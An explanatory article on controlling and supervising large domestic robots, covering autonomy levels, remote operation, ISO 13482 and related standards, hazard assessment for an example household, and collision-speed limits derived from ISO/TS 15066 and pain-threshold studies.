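# Controlling and supervising robots in the home

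## Domestic robots and the people who control them

A domestic robot is a machine that moves and acts under its own power in a private home. Most in use today are small floor cleaners. Since late 2025, companies have also been taking orders for much larger robots with arms, hands and often legs, some heavy or strong enough to injure a person.

Factories have used strong robots for decades, but they can fence the robots off and train everyone who works near them. When BMW ran a ten-month pilot of a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, at its plant in South Carolina, it put up extra safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. People won't partition their kitchens, and children, guests, older people and pets share the floor with a domestic robot without any training. Somebody still has to supervise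 the robot, which means watching, approving, correcting or stopping what it does, whether in the room or from a distance.

### Sizes and strengths

A robot vacuum weighs a few kilograms and has no arm. It can trip someone, but it cannot hold or drop anything. Stretch, made by the Californian company Hello Robot, has a wheeled base, an upright mast and one telescoping arm with a gripper. It weighs roughly 25 kg and can lift a kilogram or two, enough for a cup or a medicine bottle. Most of its weight is in the base, so it stays standing when the power goes off.

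NEO is a light humanoid from 1X, a US company with Norwegian roots. The product page, 1X's *NEO*, lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm), a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), a carrying load of 25 kg, and a maximum lift of 154 pounds (70 kg), more than twice the robot's own weight. A soft polymer lattice covers the hardware, and the joints have no open gaps that could pinch a finger. Heavy humanoids can reach about 80 kg, the weight of a grown man. Companies have mostly aimed them at factories and warehouses, but *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the heads of two of their makers, Figure and Tesla, had announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026.

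A robot that can lift a pan of hot water can also spill it on someone. Its hand must grip firmly enough to hold a wet glass but gently enough not to break the glass or injure a wrist it closes on by mistake. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes the NEO robot's hands, which have touch sensing and force control, and concludes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

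A two-legged robot can also fall, because it is actively balanced and stays upright only while its motors and controller work. By rough arithmetic, a 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, while NEO at its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second has about 29. If NEO topples from standing, its centre of mass drops by up to about 0.8 metres and releases some 250 joules. An 80 kg robot of the same height would release about 650. These falls release roughly a thousand or more times the vacuum's kinetic energy, though padding or a controlled collapse would absorb part of it.

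### How many there are

Large robots are still a tiny part of the market. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm), which were for commercial and professional use. The federation says most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Its figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry, so they are best read as minimums.

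Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, gave Bloomberg a much higher estimate of about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on an investment site, repeats his estimate with the qualification that only the low thousands actually work and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. The two counts may not conflict, since the federation leaves out shorter models and describes its 7,000 as machines for uses beyond research and entertainment. Neither count includes a figure for private homes.

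### What home robots can do now

Robots have been able to do single chores for some time. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement by Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, mentions that its machines had already folded laundry and cleaned off a table. The company wrote that the hard part was doing even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute run without anyone controlling it, but that system depended on data from the same rooms where the robot later worked.

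Figure, a Californian company, published a test of its next model, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026. It had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* recounts, and had collected no data in any of them. The robot had practised the three test tasks elsewhere; the houses, the furniture and the objects were new to it. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the scoring rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

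- In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most one minute per toy.
- It had to fold each towel within three minutes, so that the four corners met to within an inch.
- On the bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress, with the fabric smooth and a limit of one minute per pillow and per side.

There was no partial credit, and if a person stepped in for safety, the run counted as a failure.

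The robot completed 56% of the attempts, or 237 of 420 according to Леви's column in the Russian daily Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also tested a model with the same design and task training, but without prior training on the company's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. It succeeded in about 9% of attempts (8.3% in the column), so the videos account for most of the result.

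For a household, the 183 failures matter at least as much. The success rate counts a towel that is two inches out and a robot that somebody had to restrain equally as failures, although only the second is a safety problem. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. A product would also have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances, and Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot in the company's video tidied a room in about a minute and a half but needed more than five minutes for four towels.

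Companies selling household robots promise less than this. 1X says that from the first day NEO will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. The Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (smartmania.cz) describes an early press trial in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. Trials from the product's launch are a weak guide to its current software, but OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, a brief on the planned launch, notes that 1X has not specified which functions will work without human help.

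Voxel, a robot from the New York startup Tuesday Labs, is a smaller rival to NEO. It is about three and a half feet tall and priced at $20,000. The company promises that it will tidy a room, find and fetch things, and tend plants. Understanding Robots' *This startup thinks home robots need a personality* reports that the robot did little useful work, if any, in the demonstration.

### Whether NEO has reached customers

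Sources conflict on whether 1X has started deploying robots to consumers. In *1X*, a company profile for Contrary Research, Segal (2025) writes that 1X "has started initial consumer deployments". The profile was updated on 25 September 2025, a month before 1X opened pre-orders, and its detailed account of NEO mentions only internal use and early test users. The phrase most likely refers to those test users.

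The company's later statements suggest otherwise. When 1X (2026) announced full production at its factory in Hayward, California, on 30 April 2026, it wrote that the finished robots were going to its research laboratory and to internal home testing, with first customer shipments planned for 2026. At the start of October, Market Business News still described deliveries as planned. The evidence therefore supports treating NEO as a pre-order product until at least that month. A first delivery late in the year would fit the company's schedule, but any claim that it had happened would need confirmation from a customer.

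1X says it sold out its first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. But buyers could reserve a robot with a refundable $200 deposit, so the order numbers are not conclusive either.

### Autonomy levels

The word "autonomous" is too imprecise to describe any of these machines. An autonomy level describes how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task the robot does without a person. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, distinguishes four levels by how much responsibility people hand over: a single step, a whole task, a workflow of several tasks, and a standing role. The roadmap illustrates these levels with breakfast, and the table below applies them to clearing a table.

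| Level | What the person asks for | What the robot works out | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Step | "Pick up that glass." | How to reach and hold the glass | Picks each object and its destination, and checks each result |
| 2. Task | "Clear the table." | Which objects to take, in what order, and whether the table is empty | Starts the job and deals with anything left over |
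| 3. Workflow | "Clean up after dinner." | How clearing, loading the dishwasher and wiping fit together | Settles odd cases, such as what to keep |
| 4. Standing role | Nothing that evening; the household once told the robot to keep the kitchen in order | When dinner is over, and whether the half-full glass still belongs to someone | Looks in now and then, and changes the arrangement |

Direct driving ranks below the first level. A person steers the arms, and the robot does little more than keep its balance. Each level applies to a task in a particular home, so one robot can work at several levels in the same day. NEO might fetch a cup by itself in the morning and need a person to drive it while it does the laundry in the afternoon. Figure's test measured only level 2.

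Responsibility for checking the result also shifts from the person to the robot as the level rises. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a grasping routine that reports success while the robot's wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The roadmap proposes that the robot's software check after every action whether the lower-level system accepted the command, whether the movement has ended, whether the intended physical effect occurred, and whether the user now has what they wanted. At level 1 the person standing by the table sees the miss immediately, but at level 4 there may be nobody in the room to notice it.

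### Who holds control, and over what

The user sets the robot up and gives most of the instructions, but other people also have a say in what it does. Other members of the household talk to it too, and a carer may direct it for someone who cannot. A remote operator, usually employed by the manufacturer, may watch or drive it over a network from outside the home. The manufacturer also controls the robot through software, even when none of its staff is connected. 1X, for example, plans to block cooking entirely at first and to add abilities with each update, so an owner may find that the robot behaves differently although nobody at home changed a setting.

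People may control a domestic robot's goals, its actions, or its stopping. Control over goals means deciding what the robot should get done, and when. Control over actions means determining a particular movement, such as by driving the arm, correcting a grip, or sending the robot round the other side of the table. Control over stopping means being able to make the robot halt. An override is a person's replacement of the robot's current action with another, or with none. A protective stop is a halt that the robot's own safety system triggers without waiting for a person.

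*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a design in which a planning layer interprets requests and chooses among the robot's skills, while a faster layer runs the motors and keeps the body stable. A separate monitor watches for events that cannot wait for the planner, such as a person stepping into the robot's working area, and can slow or stop the motion under fixed rules. A change of goal is less urgent. If someone says "not the red cup, the blue one" while the hand is already closing, the software has to confirm that the old movement has ended and that the body is in a suitable holding position before the robot can safely act on the new goal.

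Different people can hold the three kinds of control at the same time. If an owner books a remote operator to clear the table, the owner sets the goal and the operator controls the movements. The person closest to the robot's arm may be a grandmother still sitting at the table, who has no account in the app and did not know about the booking. Goals can reasonably stay with one or two members of the household, as there are good reasons not to let a visiting child reschedule the laundry. But anyone within reach of the robot may need to stop it, including people the owner never thought to register.

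## Assessing the hazards of a large robot in a home

Before selling a robot, the manufacturer has to consider everyone who may come within its reach. It does this through a risk assessment, which means listing the hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the harm is, and deciding which risks to reduce. Engineers follow this order for both bread slicers and humanoids, as set out in ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

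### From intended use to instructions

The manufacturer first defines the intended use, including what the robot does, in which rooms, and around whom. A robot that tidies a flat for two adults needs a different assessment from the same robot in a flat where a toddler lives. The manufacturer then adds foreseeable misuse, which is anything the designer did not intend but people will predictably do. For example, a toddler will hang from the arm, and a grandparent getting up from a chair will lean on whatever is nearest. The assessment must include such misuse even if the manual forbids it, because people will do it anyway.

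Next come the hazards, or potential sources of harm. A public draft of the main standard for robots outside factories, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has 14 groups of them that apply to service robots in general. Eight matter most in a home, and each is followed here by an example from a flat:

- Batteries: a damaged lithium battery catches fire while the robot charges overnight in the hall.
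- Start-up and restart: someone stops the robot to free a sleeve from its elbow, and it starts moving again before the sleeve is out.
- Shape: a hard edge sits at the height of a toddler's eyes.
- Instability: the robot topples while walking, while carrying a load, or after something runs into it. The draft has a separate heading for each of these.
- Collision: the robot swings round with a laundry basket and hits someone behind it.
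- Mental stress: a machine that comes up silently from behind frightens people, even if it never touches them.
- Autonomous decisions: the robot takes a full cup of tea for an empty one, or a sleeping cat for a cushion.
- People's awareness of the robot: somebody walks to the bathroom at night and doesn't know that it is standing in the dark.

The other groups include noise, extreme temperatures, electromagnetic interference, wear and navigation errors.

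The assessor then estimates each risk. The draft has headings for the severity of the harm, its probability, and the possibility of avoiding it. Avoidance depends heavily on who is in the room. A healthy adult can step back from a slow arm, but a person holding a walking frame often can't. The estimates also determine how reliable a safety function has to be. If a sensor is all that keeps the robot from stepping on a child, its electronics and software must fail far less often than those of a sensor that keeps the robot from damaging the skirting board.

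Rare events add up when a robot works all day. A robot that crosses the hall 20 times a day makes about 7,300 crossings a year. If it bumps into somebody on one crossing in 10,000, the household has roughly even odds of at least one bump each year.

Engineers reduce the risks in a fixed order. They begin with safer design, which removes or reduces a hazard, such as by using a lighter arm, a weaker motor or a lower top speed. Removing a task also counts as safer design, as in 1X's plan to block cooking at first. If a risk remains, they add protective devices, such as a sensor that triggers a protective stop when someone comes too close. They rely on information (the manual, warning labels and training) only for the risk that is still left. Most of the hazard clauses in the 2024 draft follow this order and end with a heading for verification, where the manufacturer checks that the measures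 work.

Information for users comes last among safety measures because it depends on the most conditions. A robot's low weight limits the harm it can do, whoever is in the room. A sensor protects a toddler only if it is working and detects the child. An instruction helps only if somebody has read it, remembers it, and has a hand free to act on it.

A factory can partly make up for the weakness of warnings and instructions with training and fences. In a home, a toddler or a dog cannot read them, and a parent who has read the manual may be on the phone. If the robot works near the toddler 20 times a day and the adults remember to move the child 95% of the time, they still forget once a day on average.

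A safety measure can create a new hazard, so the assessor goes through the list of hazards again after adding each measure. For example, cutting power to the motors makes a robot with a heavy wheeled base safer in most situations, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over.

### ISO 13482 and its revision

Manufacturers have worked for twelve years with the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. It covers robots that fetch and carry (mobile servant robots), robots that support a person's movements (physical assistant robots) and robots that carry people. The users may be of any age or capability, and the robot may touch them. The standard also covers pets and property where appropriate. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 km/h.

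The 2014 edition came with a warning that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts. An assessor could therefore identify a collision hazard correctly and still have no agreed figure for how hard an impact could be before it caused pain or injury.

The revision widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots for personal and professional use, so a robot that loads a dishwasher no longer has to be classed as a care robot to be covered. According to the foreword of the 2024 draft, ISO has dropped the clauses on robots that carry people, added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts, and covered wearable robots in detail.

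The draft's scope now limits the standard "primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions pets or property. A footnote also tells manufacturers to consider whether the figures in certain older machine standards suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of those standards covers how fast parts of the human body approach a machine, which engineers need to know to place a sensor far enough from the danger. Figures for factory workers may be wrong for a two-year-old who runs in below table height.

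ISO had not published the new edition by late June 2026. The catalogue entry for the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, gives 24 July 2025 as the date ISO registered it for formal approval, and was still marked "Not Published" in mid-June 2026. The German listing of the project, titled *Robotics*, showed the same final draft on 23 June.

Some companies already refer to the new edition as if it had been published. The testing company Intertek, announcing its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, mentions an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". The year may anticipate publication. No later listing confirms it, so it is safer to treat the 2014 edition as current until ISO lists its successor as published. If a data sheet says "conforms to ISO 13482", it is worth asking the manufacturer which edition or draft it means.

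### Which standard covers a robot walking in a kitchen

Several other standards have titles that seem relevant. The most promising is IEC 63682, a draft from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also writes standards for appliances such as kettles and washing machines. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German edition of the draft, covers robots and mobile robots for indoor household use. It was open to objections until 15 July 2026.

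IEC 63682 appears to have begun as an earlier IEC proposal, *Household and similar electrical appliances*, whose aim was narrower than the new title suggests. Manufacturers were giving hand-operated appliances various degrees of autonomy, and the IEC committee wanted safety rules for them. The proposal excluded vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and robots covered by ISO 13482. The summary of the 2026 draft doesn't repeat these exclusions. If the final text keeps them, IEC 63682 will apply to a motorised appliance that can move about on its own, but not to a humanoid that ISO 13482 already covers.

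ISO 25785-1 deals directly with actively balanced robots. The numbers of arms, legs and wheels vary so much that the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the working group defined its subject by active balance instead of shape. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave this explanation in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard around May 2028.

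ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A note in its summary gives household robots as an example of machines outside its scope and refers readers to ISO 13482 for their safety requirements. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, even in a factory.

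A fourth project, ISO 25874, is meant to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its April 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, leaves out service robots that ISO 13482 already covers. For North America, Intertek lists UL 3300 as a requirement alongside ISO 13482 but does not describe what UL 3300 covers. Anyone relying on a UL 3300 mark would therefore need to ask whether the tests included a fall.

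| Standard | Status | Does it cover a walking robot in a kitchen? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | In force | Yes, as a mobile servant robot |
| ISO 13482, revised | Final draft in June 2026 | Yes, as a service robot in personal use |
| IEC 63682 | Draft, objections closed July 2026 | Doubtful; the original proposal excluded robots under ISO 13482 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, expected in 2028 | No, industrial sites only |
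| ISO 25874 | Working draft in April 2026 | No, if ISO 13482 covers the robot |
| UL 3300 | In use in North America | Check its scope with the manufacturer or the test house |

Another IEC standard, *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025), describes ways to measure how well wheeled indoor robots perform. It explicitly does not cover safety, so a good score is not evidence that a robot is safe.

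ISO 13482 is the only one of the six that clearly applies to a humanoid in a kitchen, and the international projects mostly leave such robots to it. Its coverage is thinnest on falls, the greatest danger from a two-legged robot. A manufacturer can assess a fall under the 2024 draft's headings for mechanical stability, stability control, and power failure or shutdown, but actively balanced robots have no part of their own, as wearable robots do. ISO started a separate project for actively balanced robots in factories because it considered the existing rules insufficient there, and no equivalent standard for homes will exist until at least 2028. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by the Humanoid Study Group of the engineers' association IEEE, also devotes a separate chapter to the risks that only humanoids bring.

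### Criticism of the standard, and the case for it

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision has a deeper problem. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety isn't a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what the person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot perceives and does next. A robot can stay within every speed and force limit and still cause an accident if someone hurries to get out of its way.

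Lee acknowledges that ISO 13482 covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use, and that related guidance mentions unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions. But he objects that there are no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise between person and robot. ISO has left the hardest questions to non-binding advice or to later revisions. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an inspector can fail a robot only for missing a requirement.

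Lee also doubts that engineers alone can decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable. Older people are often the intended users of care robots, but he says the working groups do not systematically include them. He does not think a manufacturer can avoid these problems by restricting the robot to tidy rooms and healthy adults, since such a robot would not be much use in a home.

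Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argued in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition of the standard implicitly treats homes and offices as if they had the same hazards as a street or a station. It lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. The three researchers wrote that public spaces differ because they have crowds, social norms about things like how close to come, and people who misbehave towards the robot. They called for additions to the standard or a new one.

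Most of this does not apply to an ordinary evening at home, where the robot meets the same four people, but it does apply to a child's birthday party, where the hall is crowded and a guest may push the robot to see what happens. The 2024 draft has a heading on people's awareness of robots but none on crowds or deliberate misbehaviour, although the revision now covers professional robots that work among strangers.

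ISO sets few numerical limits because, as the introduction to its 2024 draft points out, hazards depend on the type of robot, its purpose, and how people install, program and maintain it. The standard covers both powered leg braces and robots that carry trays, and a single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Where the general protective measures don't fit, the manufacturer therefore chooses measures based on its own risk assessment.

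A companion document, ISO/TR 23482-1, provides test methods. According to the British standards body BSI, it covers physical hazards, endurance, static stability, and the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions, with guidance on test conditions, the choice of samples and the test report. Tests for a robot's decisions therefore exist, although Lee's criticism might suggest otherwise. However, the tests are guidelines. The manufacturer chooses which to run and with what settings, and its risk assessment may justify different tests. A second companion document, ISO (2019), gives application guidance for people with little experience of risk assessment.

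This flexibility is reasonable for a new kind of machine, but it lets the company selling the robot choose the tests. "Static stability" also poorly describes what keeps a two-legged robot upright, so a buyer of one should ask what the manufacturer tested instead.

Lee's demand is hard to meet with current evidence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions. The committee could write a test in which the robot passes a person with a walking frame in a narrow corridor, but it would have to choose the frame, the corridor, the person's speed and the number of stumbles it would accept, with little research to guide those choices. This lack of research explains the delay but doesn't reduce the hazard. A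 manufacturer can run such a test on its own robot now and publish the settings it chose.

### An example household

Consider the example of a two-legged robot, 168 cm tall and weighing 30 kg, in a flat with a toddler, a dog and a grandparent who uses a walking frame. The table below rates five of its risks before any safety measures. "Minor" harm heals without a doctor, "serious" harm needs treatment, and "grave" harm can kill or permanently disable. The ratings are rough judgements for illustration, and a manufacturer would need tests to support them.

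| What could happen | Severity, likelihood, chance of avoiding it | Safer design | Protective device | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot steps or turns and hits the toddler, who has run up behind it | Serious; likely within a year; poor | Slow steps and turns, soft covering on feet and arms | Sensors that cover the floor on all sides and trigger a protective stop | Keep the child out of the room while it works |
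| The robot loses power or balance and falls on the toddler | Grave; rare; almost none | Wheeled base, or a low resting posture that needs no power | Reserve power to sit down after a fault | Keep the play area more than a robot's height away |
| The robot spills hot tea on the grandparent | Serious; occasional; poor | No carrying of hot liquids | Temperature sensor in the hand that blocks the grip | Never hand it a hot drink |
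| The grandparent backs away to let the robot pass, catches the frame and falls | Grave; occasional; poor | Robot waits in a wide spot and never enters an occupied corridor | Sensors that recognise the frame from a distance | Show the grandparent how to send the robot away |
| The dog runs between the robot's legs; the robot treads on it or falls | Serious for the dog, grave if the robot lands on a person; likely at first; fair | Wide stance and slow steps | Detection of low, fast-moving animals | Keep them apart for the first weeks |

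The toddler's two rows have some basis in real events. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes footage of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing that lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and kept jerking. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. Both are opinion columns, and neither indicates how often such incidents happen. The Beijing case shows that a robot on the floor may still be moving its arms and legs, so the row about falling should also include the hazard to anyone who tries to help.

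The assessor starts with the most severe hazard, even if it is not the most likely. A falling robot of this height can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres of its feet, an area of about 9 square metres, which is larger than the floor of many kitchens. A toddler sitting in that area will not get away in time. A collision from behind is more likely but usually less severe, and slower movement reduces both its likelihood and its force.

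Hot tea is the easiest of the five hazards to deal with. Banning the robot from carrying hot liquids removes almost all of the risk, but somebody may have bought it for that task. The software has to enforce the ban, because otherwise a visitor will eventually hand the robot a hot drink.

The grandparent's fall is an accident of the kind Lee describes. The robot never touches anyone, so a record of its contacts would show nothing wrong. A walking frame is roughly 60 cm wide and the corridor perhaps a metre, so the robot and the frame can't pass each other and one must wait. The measures for the toddler make this worse, because the robot stops where it is if the child runs into the corridor, leaving the grandparent stuck behind it. The assessor has to work through both rows together and let the robot back slowly out of the corridor once the child has gone.

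Under the 2014 edition, the dog may count as something to protect in its own right. Under the stated scope of the 2024 draft, it counts mainly because it can make the robot fall on a person. A careful manufacturer would keep both harm to the dog and harm to people in the table, because the family will care about the dog.

Once the measures are in place, the assessor estimates the risk in every row again and decides whether what remains is acceptable for the family. Here, only the risk from a fall is likely to remain too high. Reserve power helps if the battery runs flat, but not if a knee joint breaks or a dog runs into the robot. The only other measure is an instruction to keep the toddler 1.7 metres away, which is hard to follow because the robot will attract the child. For this flat, the manufacturer should recommend running the robot only while the child is asleep in another room or out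 of the house. If the family wants help in the afternoons, a robot on a heavy wheeled base would suit them better.

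## Limiting injury from contact and falls

A large robot can injure a person by running into them, pinning them against a wall or furniture, touching them with something sharp or hot that it is carrying, or falling on them. Engineers can calculate a permitted speed for a collision and, with more difficulty, for pinning. The calculation does not cover knives, hot pans or falls.

Contact limits, the highest force or pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body, come from industry. ISO published them in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and carried them over unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robots, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). ISO wrote the specification for industrial robots and it does not apply to others, but ISO adds that its principles can be useful elsewhere,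 so the maker of a domestic robot can borrow the limits.

### Collisions and pinning

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes between a blow from which the person can recoil and contact in which the robot traps part of the body. It limits the force on a trapped chest to 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 14 kg load. People tolerate a short blow better than steady pressure, so the specification at least doubles the limits for contact of less than half a second, to 280 N for the chest.

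To turn a force into a speed, engineers treat the robot and the person as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the formula in these steps:

1. A robot moves at speed *v* towards a person who is standing still.
2. On contact, the spring compresses until the robot and the person are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at this moment.
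3. Momentum stays the same throughout, so by then the pair has lost ½*μv*² of kinetic energy, where *μ* = 1/(1/*m*_person + 1/*m*_robot).
4. The spring has stored the lost energy. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*.
5. Setting the two amounts equal, with the contact limit as *F*, gives the highest permitted speed: *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce ISO's figures for the body. An adult chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg, which is the share of the body that takes part in the collision. With a 30 kg robot, *μ* is 17.1 kg and the permitted speed is 280/√(17.1 × 25,000), or about 0.43 metres per second. With an 80 kg robot, *μ* is 26.7 kg and the speed is 0.34 m/s. The same calculation for other parts of the body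 gives very different speeds:

| Part of the body | Limit for a short blow | Stiffness | Effective mass | Permitted speed, 30 kg robot | Permitted speed, 80 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.43 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.53 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.33 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.23 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

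A free hand is light, so even a fast robot only knocks it aside, but the shin is stiff and has the body's weight behind it. NEO's listed walking speed of 1.4 m/s is more than three times the permitted speed for the chest. At that speed, the model gives a peak force of about 920 N, without accounting for the robot's soft cover.

These speeds assume that the robot's full mass takes part in the collision, a cautious choice for a walking robot. ISO/TS 15066 lets engineers count only half the mass of the moving parts, plus the load. With that estimate, the permitted speed of a 30 kg robot with empty hands rises from 0.43 to 0.54 m/s. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how engineers interpret the specification, calls this estimate simplified and inaccurate. Anyone checking a manufacturer's calculation needs to know which mass it used.

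Pinning a person against a wall is more dangerous than hitting someone who is free to move at the same speed. The pinned person cannot recoil, so *μ* becomes the robot's whole mass, and the lower force limit of 140 N applies. The permitted speed drops to about 0.16 m/s for the 30 kg robot and 0.10 m/s for the 80 kg one, and even these speeds are safe only if the motors stop pushing.

The line between pinning and a short blow is also unclear. If a robot briefly squeezes a hand against a table, the contact counts as pinning because the hand cannot escape, but also as a short blow because it ends quickly. The allowed force for a short blow is twice that for pinning. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) separates them by duration, with a limit of 280 N on the back of the hand for the first half second and 140 N after that.

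Force limits give almost no protection when a robot holds a sharp object. Behrens and Pliske report in *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) that the pressure limit for slow contact on the breastbone is 120 N per square centimetre. A knife point with an area of one square millimetre reaches that pressure at 1.2 N, about the weight of a small apple. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the expert Nelson Shea explains that a force-limited robot still needs proper guarding if it handles a knife. Kitchens have no such guards, so the designer has to forbid knives or make the robot carry them in a closed container. Force limits also don't prevent burns from a hot pan, which can happen without any pressure.

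### Where the limits come from

The limits mark the onset of pain in healthy adults, which takes much less force than severe injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on each of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt.

Sources differ on how much of the specification is based on the Mainz study. Zanella and colleagues present it as one of two foundations for the limits. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that the limits and stiffness values came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. Most likely, the Mainz study supplied the pressure limits and the survey supplied the force limits and stiffnesses, since Behrens and Pliske credit Mainz only with the pressure limits for slow contact. If so, the speed formula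 depends on the less well-tested numbers.

Behrens and Pliske report on experiments that the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF carried out with more than 100 volunteers between 2015 and 2019. For slow contact, an experimenter turned a hand crank that pressed a rod against the volunteer, who operated a switch when the pressure began to hurt. For impacts, a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg struck the volunteer a little faster each time, at up to 1.25 m/s, until they said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones kept volunteers from tensing their muscles before the blow. The project's doctors ruled out all tests on the neck muscle because a volunteer might have lost consciousness.

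The resulting limits for a blow to the chest were 110 N on the breastbone and 120 N on the muscle beside it, less than half of ISO's 280 N. The doubling rule for short blows also failed on the breastbone, where the limit for a blow was only 1.2 times the limit for slow pressure. But some parts of the body tolerated more than ISO allows, such as the fingertips, where the limits were above 400 N.

Using 110 N in the formula lowers the permitted speed of a 30 kg robot from 0.43 to about 0.17 m/s. This is only a rough estimate, because Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining new limits with the old stiffness values gives incorrect results.

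Contact within a limit can still hurt. Following ISO/TS 15066, Behrens and Pliske set each limit at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three out of four volunteers had felt pain at or below that force.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact with machines of all kinds, also considers how often contact happens. It allows blows of up to 44 N any number of times. Stronger blows, up to 120 N, are acceptable only if the same person receives no more than one a day, and they may still cause minor bruising. This distinction is useful in a home, where the same few people meet the robot every day. ISO sent the draft back to its committee in early 2026, so the numbers may change.

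### Children and older people

None of these sources gives a contact limit for children or frail older people, who are most at risk in a home. Fraunhofer rejected study applicants past working age, and its doctors turned away anyone with a condition that might cause complications. ISO's draft report focuses on adults.

A designer also can't adapt the formula to children just by entering a child's weight. With the adult figures for force and stiffness, entering the weight of a 12 kg toddler raises the permitted speed of a 30 kg robot from 0.43 to 0.60 m/s. The speed rises because a lighter body moves away more easily, which lowers the force on the chest. But the collision pushes the toddler backwards at 0.4 m/s or more, and the child will probably fall over.

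The formula covers only the tissue where the robot touches the person, so it leaves out injuries from a fall after the contact. ISO's draft report also excludes these injuries. A bump within every limit can still knock over a grandparent who uses a walking frame, and the fall can break a hip.

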